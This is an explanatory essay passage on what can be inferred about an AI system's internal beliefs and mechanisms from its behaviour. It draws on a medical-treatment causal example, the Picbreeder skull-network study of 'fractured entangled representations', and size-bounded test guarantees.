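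| Patients | Causal model | A works | B works | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | Either | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug | Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug | Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can't tell which model guides the system, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The data slightly narrow the range of B's possible advantage over A. The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients who already had that level of blood pressure. Among them, B works for everyone and A for half, which adds 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. The other 60% might all do better on A or all do better on B, so the overall advantage lies between −40 and +80 points. If more than two-thirds of patients already had that level, with the same success rates, B would be better under every model that fits the data, and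 the observer could rule out A.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind under which an observer can rule out a decision. Seeing the agent in more environments tightens the limits on what it might decide. But if people tell the agent only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the existing data can't rule out any decision.

Some of the system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. One definition of fairness requires a patient's expected outcome to be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with a model in which the system's decisions are fair by this definition. The system's beliefs about harm are slightly easier to infer. If harm means that a patient would have done better with the other treatment, the share of patients the system expects to harm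 by choosing B over A is between 0 and 40%.

These results don't contradict the world-model theorem by Bellot, Richens, Everitt and others. That theorem assumes the investigator can give the agent any goal and see how it responds, whereas here the observer only has data from environments the agent has already been in. If we could tell the medical system about the second drug and ask what it would prescribe, we would know which treatment it prefers. A policy, as defined at the start, already includes its answer.

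### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two systems can produce identical outputs and still differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small neural networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. Researchers can also draw each internal neuron's response as a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds its output.

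One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software altered and combined the networks that generated them. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performed exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. They used *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

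The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in its final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the skull in ways that make no visual sense. The same contrast appears for a butterfly and an apple, where one weight in the bred network only swings the apple's stem.

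They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing each side of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They also considered whether their way of displaying the neurons had hidden the order, but looking along other directions in the network's internal space did not reveal it.

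The cause may be the order of learning. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry long before anything resembling a skull, so later pictures inherited that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues recount a 2011 experiment in which networks evolved towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets ended up larger than the networks that first produced those images. This suggests that having a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

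Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things. Learning changes the weights, and small changes to the bred network's weights produce other plausible faces, while small changes to the trained network's weights mostly produce damaged skulls. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it by teaching both networks a second face and comparing their progress. A training algorithm also changes many weights together, in directions that reduce the error, so changing one weight at a time is only a rough guide to how fast a network would learn. The evidence also covers only three pictures, all chosen by people who probably liked symmetry.

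The evidence from language models is less direct. The 2020 model GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4 has one general way of adding or simply more separate ways that work.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the skull result in causal terms, as a case where two representations agree on every observation but disagree when somebody intervenes. The same is true of the two medical models. The skull result also shows that Bennett's term "causal intermediary" specifies little about a mechanism, since both networks satisfy the same constraint on their outputs.

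### Whole policies and limited mechanisms

Whether the two skull networks have the same policy depends on what counts as an input. If their weights are fixed and the only inputs are pixel positions, they have the same policy, and either kind of organisation can produce it. But if each network goes on learning, new training examples are inputs too. If one network then learned a second face faster, the two would have different policies, and a score that covered long enough histories would reflect this. The picture of the skull would be only a small sample of what each network could do. If the two never behaved differently after any history, the fracture would not reduce reward and would matter only to somebody who wanted to understand or edit the network.

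From a whole policy, we can therefore infer a lot about what information a mechanism contains, but not how the mechanism organises it. We can infer much less from a finite record of behaviour, because a machine with no size limit could store the right response to every case in the record and act at random in all others.

We can infer more from a program's test record if we know a limit on the program's size. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. A program that fails more than 1% of possible tests has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of passing m tests drawn at random. With about 70,000 tests, the chance that even one program within this limit passes them all despite failing more than 1% of possible tests is below one in a thousand. For programs of up to a trillion bits, the same guarantee requires about 70 trillion tests.

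Someone who knows that a mechanism is small can infer from its successes that it will probably go on succeeding, and that it isn't just repeating stored cases. But the observer has to learn the size limit from something other than those successes. The inference also assumes that later cases come from the same source as the tests. Testing the medical system on any number of patients who don't take the second drug wouldn't show what it would prescribe to patients who do.
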